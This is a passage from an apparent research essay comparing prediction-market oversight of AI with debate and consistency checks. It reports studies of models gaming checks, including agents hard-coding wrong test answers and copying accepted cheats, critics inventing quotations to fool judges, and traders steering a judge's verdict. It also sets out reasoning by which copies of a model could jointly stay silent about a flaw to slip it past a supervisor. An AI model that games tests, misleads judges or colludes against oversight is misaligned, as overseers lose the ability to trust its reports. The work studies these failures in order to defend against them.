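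Random audits save less of that time in training than they seem to. The earlier 2% audits raised the standard deviation of a trade's profit from 55 to 415. The operator would therefore need about 57 times as many trades to estimate the average profit equally well, which would require slightly more rulings than if the judge ruled on every question.

The operator also decides which trades each reward covers. If training rewards each trade only for its own profit, Alice's best first move is honest, but if it rewards her total profit on the question, she can learn to wait or bluff.

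Play money can work without motivating traders. In Begin and colleagues' market, agents carried their winnings forward, which gave accurate agents more influence whether or not the money motivated them.

There is much less evidence that play money makes a model try harder or report its beliefs more honestly. In Todasco's betting pilot, staking coins made no clear difference to accuracy, and the success of the larger bets doesn't show that the models cared about winning. Begin and colleagues' agents stayed overconfident even though it cost them money.

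None of these experiments trained a model on its winnings, so they can't show which kind of payment works better in a market. If outside companies supplied the traders, an operator could pay those companies real money, which would give them a reason to train their models for profit.

Researchers could cheaply test whether play money affects a model's answers by asking it the same questions under two payment rules. One prompt would describe the logarithmic rule, which rewards honesty. The other would describe a payment equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which rewards exaggeration. If the model answered the same way under both rules, the operator could leave out the money and ask for an honest probability. If its answers changed as the theory predicts, the operator would also have to take waiting and bluffing seriously.

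## What if traders collude or can influence the verdict?

The traders described so far want only to profit from the contract. An AI trader might also want something outside the market, such as getting a flawed answer past the supervisor, especially if a copy of the same model wrote it. It could then move the price, agree with other traders to ignore an error, or influence the judge.

### What it costs to push a price

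In the pictures example, suppose "ruled wrong" is accurately priced at 0.80, and a manipulator wants to lower the price to 0.20 so that the operator accepts the answer. In an LMSR, it has to buy "ruled right" contracts at a total cost of b ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39*b*. It makes a profit of the same amount if the judge rules the answer right, but this happens only 20% of the time.

| | *b* = 100 | *b* = 1,000 |
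|---|---|---|
| Money needed to push the price from 0.80 to 0.20 | 139 | 1,386 |
| Manipulator's expected loss | 83 | 832 |
| Money needed to push it back | 139 | 1,386 |
| Expected profit from pushing it back | 83 | 832 |
| Most the operator can lose, opening at 0.50 | 69 | 693 |

Whoever corrects the price collects what the manipulator loses. A larger *b* raises the cost of distorting the price and the cost of correcting it in the same proportion, so it doesn't help honest traders who have less money than the manipulator. It does help when the manipulator has a limited amount to gain. One that gains 500 from an accepted answer would be willing to lose 83, but not 832.

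Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In their model, the other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by ten points, they adjust for ten points, so the expected push has no effect. Only the unpredictable part moves the price, and informed traders can profit from the errors it creates. More traders then find it worthwhile to become informed, which can raise accuracy on average.

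This claim is about averages, as Hanson stresses in his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*. A particular attempt at manipulation can still succeed if the other traders underestimate how badly somebody wants to move the price. Suppose a trader sees the price drop from 0.80 to 0.20 and can't tell whether the seller knew something. If checking the answer costs 20 and correcting a false price earns 83 at *b* = 100, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the seller was a manipulator is above 24%. At *b* = 1,000, which means a bigger subsidy, the threshold is 2.4%. Manipulators therefore do best when other traders don't expect them, and a bigger subsidy makes it worthwhile to check even when manipulation seems unlikely.

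The argument also depends on a trader who can tell that the price is wrong and has 139 that isn't tied up in other bets. If the traders are all copies that misread the third child's count, none of them can tell. The verdict also must not depend on the price. If the contract pays the closing price, a manipulator who trades last can move the price back to 0.20, and a trader who had corrected it to 0.80 gets paid as if 0.20 were the truth.

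A reader of Hanson's post reasonably asked how an insider with real information can move the price if traders discount unexplained trades as possible manipulation. Chen, Gao and colleagues find a version of this problem in their own model. Traders can't establish trust when they are unsure whether somebody has an outside incentive and that incentive would be large enough. The insider in the pictures example can get around this by showing that 13 + 28 = 41, but an insider with only a hunch has no such proof to show.

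### Small pushes last longer

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. For each market, they chose at random whether to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. Each change cost at most $2, based on the rate at which users could convert winnings into charitable donations.

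The price gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down started at about 10 points and shrank to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A follow-up with a currency that users could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar results. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching question on Metaculus, where traders could find another forecast.

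This is a real problem for the optimistic view, though the markets were small (27 traders on average at the time of the push) and the pushes were modest. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that larger pushes would look less plausible and so persist less. Under the LMSR, larger pushes are also more profitable to correct. At *b* = 100, a trader can expect to earn 0.50 by correcting a push from 0.50 to 0.55, but 83 by correcting the push from 0.80 to 0.20. Spending 20 to check an answer would therefore be worthwhile only for the larger push.

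Small price manipulations matter most when the operator uses a cutoff. If the operator accepts every answer with a price of "wrong" below 0.50, a manipulator can get an answer accepted by moving the price from 0.52 to 0.49, at an expected cost of 0.18. The operator should send answers near the cutoff to the judge, or at least treat 0.49 and 0.52 the same way.

*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by Huang and Shoham, proposes another remedy, trade limits, which cap how far the price can change at a time. The manipulator they study doesn't care about losing money and pretends to have received one of the strongest possible clues. With a cap of 0.10 per trader, moving the price from 0.80 to 0.20 would take six traders. But correcting it would also take six, so the operator would need several informed traders instead of one. A manipulator with six accounts could also make the whole move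 alone.

### Copies can keep quiet together

Traders who collude only for profit do little damage to an LMSR market that a judge settles independently. Their combined winnings depend only on the opening and closing prices, and a group that shares its winnings maximizes what it expects to earn by moving the closing price to its honest estimate. The group may delay revealing its information, but it has no reason to withhold it altogether.

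This changes if the traders have an outside motive. Suppose ten copies of a model trade on the pictures contract, all notice the mistake, and all want the answer to pass. If they stay silent, the price stays at 0.50. The first copy to break the silence expects to earn 19, so a copy that treats the others' choices as fixed has a reason to break it. But a copy could also reason that the other nine have the same weights and instructions, so they will reach the same conclusion it does. Its choice is then between all ten staying silent and all ten disclosing the mistake. It can choose silence without communicating with the others, because its own reasoning is a good predictor of theirs.

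The operator couldn't detect this from the price, since ten copies that missed the mistake would also leave it at 0.50. One informed trader from outside the group could break the agreement if it had the 92 needed to move the price to 0.80. The agreement would even protect that trader's profit, because no copy would have traded before it.

Markets that settle on their own last forecast are much easier to rig. With an opening price of 0.50 and *b* = 100, traders who honestly move the forecast to 0.80 earn 19 between them. If they all push it towards 1, or all towards 0, they earn almost 69 without needing to look at the question. They only have to pick the same end, which copies of the same model could do by following their first impression.

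*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) includes algorithmic collusion among the failures that can arise from a market's rules as well as from the traders. It argues that adaptive agents may learn to avoid competing too aggressively if the rules reward it. That fits the contrast between the two kinds of settlement, but it is a position paper without experiments. A direct test on oversight markets would be fairly simple. Researchers could give copies of a model an answer with a mistake the copies can reliably find, tell some of them that a copy wrote it, and see whether the price changes. Adding a trader from another developer would show whether competition restores the price.

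### Cheating that spreads

The evidence on how misconduct spreads between agents is better. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid repeated the key conditions on five other commercial models.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could honestly fail the test or report the task, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer. In the team conditions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

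| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

(The rows come from three different experiments, so the differences between them are only approximate.)

Catching a cheat therefore wasn't enough to stop other agents from cheating. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents that cheating is allowed and how to do it, while a rejected one still shows them how. Models differed a lot, however. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

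Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. No agents cheated on a second problem.

These agents weren't colluding. They had no common goal, no money at stake, and a task no honest program could pass. A market price would also pass on less than a file of working code, because a number doesn't show other traders how to copy a method. The results apply more directly to designs in which traders post arguments or evidence. If a trader there wins money with a made-up claim about three independent reviewers, the other traders can see the claim and that it won money.

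Simply telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. This is a problem for any market, because traders need an equivalent statement of what settles the contract.

Warnings also worked better before a cheat was accepted into the record. When a cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate warned them. When the cheat was already accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An operator should therefore let traders challenge a claim before the market pays for it. This requires at least one honest trader who recognises the trick, and preferably two.

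### A judge who reads the price

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. The assumption fails if the judge looks at the market before ruling.

Suppose the judge half trusts the price, so that the chance of a "wrong" ruling is 0.30 + 0.5 × price. At a price of 0.60 the chance is also 0.60, and no other price matches the chance it produces. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

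A lone trader who moves the price from 0.50 to the honest price of 0.60 at *b* = 100 expects to earn 2.0. If the trader moves it to 0.82 instead, the chance of a "wrong" ruling rises to 0.71 and the expected earnings rise to 5.5. The price is then 11 points too high, and the judge is 11 points more likely to rule "wrong" than at the honest price. The trader earns more despite the inaccurate price because the judge has become more predictable, and forecasts of predictable outcomes score better. For example, the expected logarithmic score is −0.69 for an honest forecast of 0.50 and −0.33 for one of 0.90.

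Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the report as close to a fixed point as the operator likes, but it then rewards accuracy very unevenly. With this judge, keeping the error below 0.01 by their method would make accuracy near two thirds count about 360 times as much as accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

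More traders help. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which everyone reports at once, each trader's score depends on its own report, and the price is the average weighted by money. A trader with a small share barely moves the price, so it does best to report nearly what it believes. For the same judge, with the logarithmic rule:

| Traders with equal money | Price | Chance of a "wrong" ruling |
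|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

This requires the money to be spread among traders who decide independently. Ten copies that reason as a single trader would move the price back to 0.82.

Trading in turn is more dangerous. Oesterheld and colleagues say that scoring each trader relative to the previous one wouldn't matter in their game, but it does matter when one trader can move the price far. If the first trader leaves the price at 0.82, a second and final trader earns 13 by returning it to 0.60 but 33 by pushing it down to 0.17, after which the judge rules "wrong" less than 40% of the time. The verdict would then depend heavily on who traded last.

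The simplest remedy is to hide the price until the judge has ruled. The judge loses whatever help the price could have given, but the operator can still use prices on questions that the judge never sees. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead constructs a simple class of scoring rules that, in a model with audits, removes the incentive to manipulate.

### Making two predictors compete

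Some forecasts unavoidably affect the outcome because people use them to make decisions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care and turns out too high, while a forecast of 20% prevents it and turns out too low. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care and at a 90% risk.

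A single predictor still has a reason to lie if the hospital asks for a forecast for each course of action and chooses the one with the lower predicted risk. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets the care and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.50. If it claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care, and the predictor is scored on its honest forecast of 90% without care, for a better expected score of −0.33. Nobody discovers the lie, because the hospital never gives the care.

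Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the average score of the others:

Payment = own score − average score of the other predictors

The payments always add up to zero. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome now gains nothing, because it improves everybody's score equally. The hospital also has to use a suitable rule for combining forecasts, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each option:

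- If both predictors are honest, the patient gets the care and both earn zero.
- If only one claims a 95% risk with care, the hospital believes the other's 20% and provides the care. The liar loses 1.91 and the honest predictor gains 1.91.
- If both tell the lie, the hospital withholds the care and both earn zero. Either could gain 1.91 by switching to the truth.

Two predictors are enough, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this property must have the same zero-sum form, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the incentive by accident. If the decision-maker averages the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one, the result holds for two predictors but can fail for three or more, because one honest predictor may not outweigh the rest. Hudson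 (2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the result holds for larger groups if predictors can change their reports together, since the others can then coordinate to profit from a liar.

The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action. That is a strong assumption for the questions where a supervisor needs help. If only one predictor knows about a flaw, the theorem doesn't apply, and Hudson leaves that case to future work.

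The experiments relaxed this a little. Hudson trained small models to predict which of eight outcomes would follow each of eight actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose an action. A model without a competitor learned to steer the choice. It became very accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept rising.

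In one version, the competitor was a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to get two slightly different predictions. Both versions prevented the steering. When Hudson started from a model that had already learned to steer, the version with different predictions removed the steering faster and more completely than training in which predictions couldn't affect the choice. These experiments used a toy environment with randomly generated probabilities, so they are weak evidence about language models predicting a human judge.

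Collusion could still make the scheme fail. Two predictors that tell the same lie earn zero, the same as if both told the truth, so they lose nothing by lying. Two copies that each expect the other to reason identically also can't expect to gain the 1.91, because they would switch to the truth together. Hudson's training avoided this by holding the competitor's prediction fixed during each update, which rewards a model for outperforming its copy. A more capable model that reasons about its copy when it answers might not treat the copy as an opponent, so an operator would be safer pairing the model with a predictor that has no reason to tell the same lie.

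## How do markets compare with debate?

Debate is older than market making, and Hubinger based his scheme on it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe one run of training as a game:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
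4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

After training, the operator only needs the opening answer.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear most of the relevant facts, such as which place has better beaches, and only has to follow one line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If Alice opened with a poor destination, Bob could win by naming a better one, so she should open with the best she knows.

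Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues leave that question to experiments. In their small experiment, two programs argued over the digit in an image by revealing its pixels to a weak classifier. After six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate.

Debate needs far fewer participants than a market. Two copies of one model can argue the two sides, and neither needs money to do so. The debaters should be about equally skilled, since a much more skilled one might win with the worse answer, and the judge must be able to tell which of two arguments is better. Like market making, though, debate lacks a crowd's range of knowledge, so nobody will object to a mistake that both debaters make.

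### Adding up a long list

In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Rohin Shah argued that debate can do much more than market making with the same judge. In his example, the judge wants the sum of a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time.

Take the list 3, 7, 4, 9, 5, 2, 8, 6, which adds up to 44. Suppose Alice claims 45:

1. She says that the first four numbers add up to 23 and the last four to 22. The judge checks that 23 + 22 = 45. Bob disputes the 22.
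2. She says that 5 and 2 make 7 and that the last two numbers make 15. The judge checks that 7 + 15 = 22. Bob disputes the 15.
3. She says that the last two numbers are 8 and 7. Bob disputes the 7.

The judge looks at the last number, sees a 6, and declares Bob the winner. Every round halves the disputed part of the list, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds and a list of a million takes about twenty. The judge can ignore the undisputed halves because if the claim about one of them had been false, Bob would have won by disputing it.

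In market making, the judge can't rely on an opponent in this way. If the arguer says that the last four numbers add up to 21, the judge can't check this and has no particular reason to believe it. The arguer therefore has to go through every addition, 7 for the short list and 1,023 for the list of 1,024.

Hubinger replied that one argument is enough if the arguer may cite the predictor's answers to other questions. The judge would accept only two kinds of argument:

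- A list with one number in it adds up to that number.
- A longer list adds up to *z* because the predictor says that its two halves add up to *x* and *y*, and *x* + *y* = *z*.

If the predictor is right about short lists, only the correct total for a list twice as long can pass this test. The arguer can correct any wrong forecast, so a fully trained predictor gives the right total immediately.

This moves most of the work into training. To get the total of 1,024 numbers right this way, the predictor must also get the totals of the halves, the quarters and so on right, 2,047 questions in all. Shah objected that the judge would be relying on a predictor that is still learning for answers the judge can't verify. Another commenter added that mistakes accumulate. If the predictor makes a new mistake on one question in a thousand, and the mistakes never cancel out, all 2,047 answers are right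 only 13% of the time. The judge would then usually endorse a wrong total, and training would penalise a predictor for giving the right one.

### Which problems each method could solve

Shah made the same point using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. These comparisons model the judge as a program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length.

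A single arguer can convince such a judge by finding a proof short enough to check, and the problems that can be solved this way form the class NP. Winning a debate is more complicated, because Alice must say something that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on until the judge sides with her. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes playing Go perfectly when the number of turns is limited.

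In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger then worked out what citations add. The table combines Shah's estimate with the updated list in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Each class contains the ones above it.

| Class | Problems it contains | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check | Market making without citations |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with limited memory, however long it takes | Debate |
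| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time | Market making with citations |
| NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that takes exponential time to check | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | A computer can decide them at all | Market making with citations and pointers |

(A pointer is a label for a text too long to read, which lets the judge refer to the text without reading it all.)

The proof for R uses the same trick as the list. Any computation is a series of small steps, so the judge checks one step and relies on the predictor for the result of the later steps.

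On paper, then, market making ranks above debate. But Hubinger's proofs show only that perfectly trained models would give the correct answer, not that the judge could confirm it. The proofs also give only lower bounds, so debate may be able to do more than the table shows. One commenter raised the more basic objection that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time, then no real model can play the optimal strategies the proofs rely on. Another replied that the classes are only an analogy for how far a method can extend a judge's abilities, which seems the most sensible way to read the table. A debate about 1,024 numbers needs ten good moves from each side, while the cited version needs a predictor that is reliable on thousands of questions, and this practical difference probably matters more than the ranking.

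### Arguments that go in circles

Citations also allow two false answers to support each other. In Shah's example, the arguer defends "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8. If anyone questions that answer, the arguer cites the predictor's answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A person would spot this immediately, but Shah asks the reader to imagine equations so long that the judge can check only the algebra connecting them.

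The list example avoids circular citations because each citation is about a shorter list. Hubinger thinks the judge could, in theory, insist on something similar for any problem a computer can solve. Shah doubted that a human judge could do this in practice. It isn't obvious, for instance, what a smaller version of Wei Dai's question about liberal democracy would be.

A third commenter was more hopeful, arguing that a judge who knows a half-trained predictor is more reliable on simple questions should prefer arguments that build up from them, so correct answers would gradually spread to harder questions. The commenter conceded that this is less natural outside computation, where there may be no obvious simpler case. Shah agreed that circularity might not matter, since a true claim usually has many arguments in its favour. He wanted to see experiments.

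Debate handles short circular arguments better than markets do because the judge sees the whole argument and the opponent can point out where it repeats. This fails if the circle is longer than the transcript. Shah hoped that such a debate would end in a stalemate instead of a win for the dishonest side, though he said he had barely thought about it. One suggested remedy is to deduct part of a debater's score each time it takes an argument a level deeper. A debater with a circular argument would then keep losing points without ever reaching a statement that the judge can check.

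### The better case or the final opinion

A debater learns to give the answer that wins, while Hubinger's predictor learns to forecast the judge's opinion after every argument. Hubinger considers this training goal broader than debate's when a question has many possible answers, because a debate covers only the two most convincing positions.

Each debate tests Alice's answer against only one rival, but Bob can defend any answer he likes, so hers has to be able to beat them all. Debate and markets do differ when the judge's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii and Hawaii to Bali. Whichever destination Alice names, Bob can name one the judge prefers, so debate has no stable answer. A judge who had heard the case for all three would still have to choose one, and a predictor in a market could forecast that choice.

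A forecast can also show how sure the judge is. A judge who has to pick a winner may side with a claim's defender every time, whether the evidence makes the claim 60% or 99% likely. A good predictor would report 0.60 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, which helps an operator decide which answers to check again.

### Does training settle down?

Debate has a clear advantage in theory here. Shah thought it should be possible to prove that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, reaches debate's equilibrium, because the game is zero-sum. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a reason to want that equilibrium, because in its protocols the debater on the correct side has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, so the transcripts are no longer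 short, as they were in the list example.

Market making has no such convergence result, and its two models don't play a zero-sum game. In Shah's coin example, the arguer's best move was always the one the predictor didn't expect.

A theorem about ideal players doesn't guarantee how language models will behave, though. Irving and colleagues worried that models might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then start losing to liars again. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles when they trained a model to play both sides, solver and critic, in a debate about mathematics. They matched versions of the solver against versions of the critic from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear cycles. This was only one game on one kind of problem, but the market-making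 experiments by Holmes and by Gho and colleagues involved no training, so they couldn't test for these cycles.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the list example, Bob wins because he can find the wrong half. Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. But Alice divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those claims is false, and finding it would mean factoring the number, which is impractical for a number this large. In ordinary debate, Bob has to pick a range to dispute and will probably pick one that Alice is right about.

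Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. Instead of finding the false claim, he puts a probability on each one. Alice then chooses a claim whose probability she considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones. A human judge rules on the claim at the end of the chain. In each round, Alice's reward is:

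stake × direction × (result − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice says Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The result is 1 or 0. Alice's payoff is the profit on a contract bought or sold at Bob's price, so the protocol is close to a small market in which Bob sets prices and Alice is the only trader. Until the final round, a random draw from Bob's own probabilities for the smaller claims determines the result. Alice therefore makes money if his probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its parts.

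If the ten ranges all look equally likely to contain the factor, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't do better than chance against those prices, so her false argument earns nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always hold a dishonest Alice to almost nothing while using not much more computing power than she does. (An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which they corrected in a revision dated July 2026.)

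The protocol is harder on an honest Alice, who is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies could turn out to be flawed without overturning the majority. A mathematical proof is much less stable, since a single false step ruins it. For a proof of 1,000 steps, split into ten parts at each of three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of only 0.0001, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reward that small might easily have no effect in training. Splitting the proof into more parts at each level would reduce the number of levels, but the theorem's limit on Bob's computing grows about eightfold with each extra part.

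### Early experiments with debate

In most of the 2024 experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued over comprehension questions about a story that only they could read. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after debates between especially persuasive models, and 54% of the time without debate.

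A Google DeepMind team tried debate on more kinds of question the same year. Quanta Magazine reports that debate always improved accuracy, but that depends on what debate is compared with. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) confirms that judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the researchers assigned the consultant a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy a weak baseline. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

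Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure anyway. A judge who believes everything would look accurate as long as the model happened to be honest, even though such a judge provides no oversight. They instead measure how much better a model scores with the judge when it argues for the right answer than when it argues for a wrong one. Their test used 100 grade-school maths problems, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model:

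| Method | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The highest possible score is 2. The scores imply that, on easy questions, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.85 after debates in which both sides speak at once, modestly higher than the 0.81 it gave when it worked alone. Consultancy did very badly, apparently because a model that answers the judge's questions has more chances to mislead it. Sudhir and colleagues list market making as a proposal their software could evaluate, but they didn't test it.

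### Debate experiments in 2026

Newer studies say more about when debate works. For *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, researchers had one model solve a problem and a copy of it act as critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and compared debate with a version in which the solver argued for its answer and nobody criticised it. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers:

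| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The researchers think two things separate the successes from the failures. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A market similarly needs someone who knows more than the current price reflects, but its traders can act on that knowledge without first persuading the judge.

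Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique was enough. This is encouraging for operators on a budget, but it doesn't support the idea that long exchanges help uncover harder truths. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a blog post about the same work, also discusses whether a critic might miss the same errors as a judge from its own model family. The researchers planned to test critics from other families, the same remedy a market operator would try for correlated traders.

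Kenton and colleagues trained the models instead of only prompting them. The solver wrote an answer to a maths problem, the critic attacked it, and a weaker judge's verdict decided both rewards. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with the critic but fell without one. An operator with no answer key can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

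Debate needed some adjustments to reach this result. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge was biased towards. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. With a deliberately weakened judge, critics made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped in that case, unlike in the experiment without training. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar training experiment, and Kenton and colleagues report that its solver became more accurate while its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

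They also tested models instructed to mislead the judge. Training overrode the instructions, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as usual. Even when both sides had such instructions and the judge was weak, peak accuracy held up, although the judge made more mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about debaters that might cooperate against the judge, but a goal the model had learned earlier might be harder to train away than a prompt.

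People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments in which 507 people judged questions on unfamiliar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The questions were designed so that about half the judges would start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but didn't improve after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

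Human accuracy was highest, at 65.3%, when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote. Discussion was riskier, because on panels of identical model judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed on panels of different models. An operator who wants several judges should probably collect their votes before they talk.

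### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a well-matched test of whether debate beats a market. Gho and colleagues compared the two but didn't describe their set-up, and Begin and colleagues ran their comparison without a judge.

An easy way to compare market making with debate would be to use the benchmark by Sudhir and colleagues. Researchers could keep the same questions and judge, replace the debate with an arguer's messages, and give both methods the same amount of compute. Since market making doesn't assign anyone an answer to defend, they would have to compare how well a predictor is rewarded, based on the judge's final opinion, for forecasting the right answer with how well it is rewarded for forecasting the wrong one.

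Training could change the result, so the more informative test would repeat the experiment by Kenton and colleagues with a predictor and an arguer. Their critic was rewarded more when the judge rejected a solution, and it learned to nitpick correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them. Hubinger's arguer is rewarded for moving the forecast in either direction, so it would have a reason to defend a correct solution that the predictor underrates. That reward might remove the nitpicking, but it might also be hard to learn from. When Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, the critic improved only slowly.

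## How do markets compare with consistency checks and rewards for agreement?

Debate and market making need a judge who can follow an argument, while a consistency check needs only one model, some related questions and a rule of logic.

In the pictures example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to the claim that 31 is the wrong total and, when asked separately, 0.60 to the claim that 31 is right. If it bets at those odds, it will pay 0.60 for a contract on each claim. Exactly one of the contracts pays 1, so the model spends 1.20 to get 1 back. Whoever sells it the pair makes 0.20 without looking at the pictures. If the model had given 0.40 to both claims, a trader would have bought the pair from it for 0.80 and made the same profit. Economists call a riskless profit like this arbitrage.

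The profit is the same whichever claim is true, so nobody has to settle the bet. This profit proves that at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

### Chess positions and forecasts

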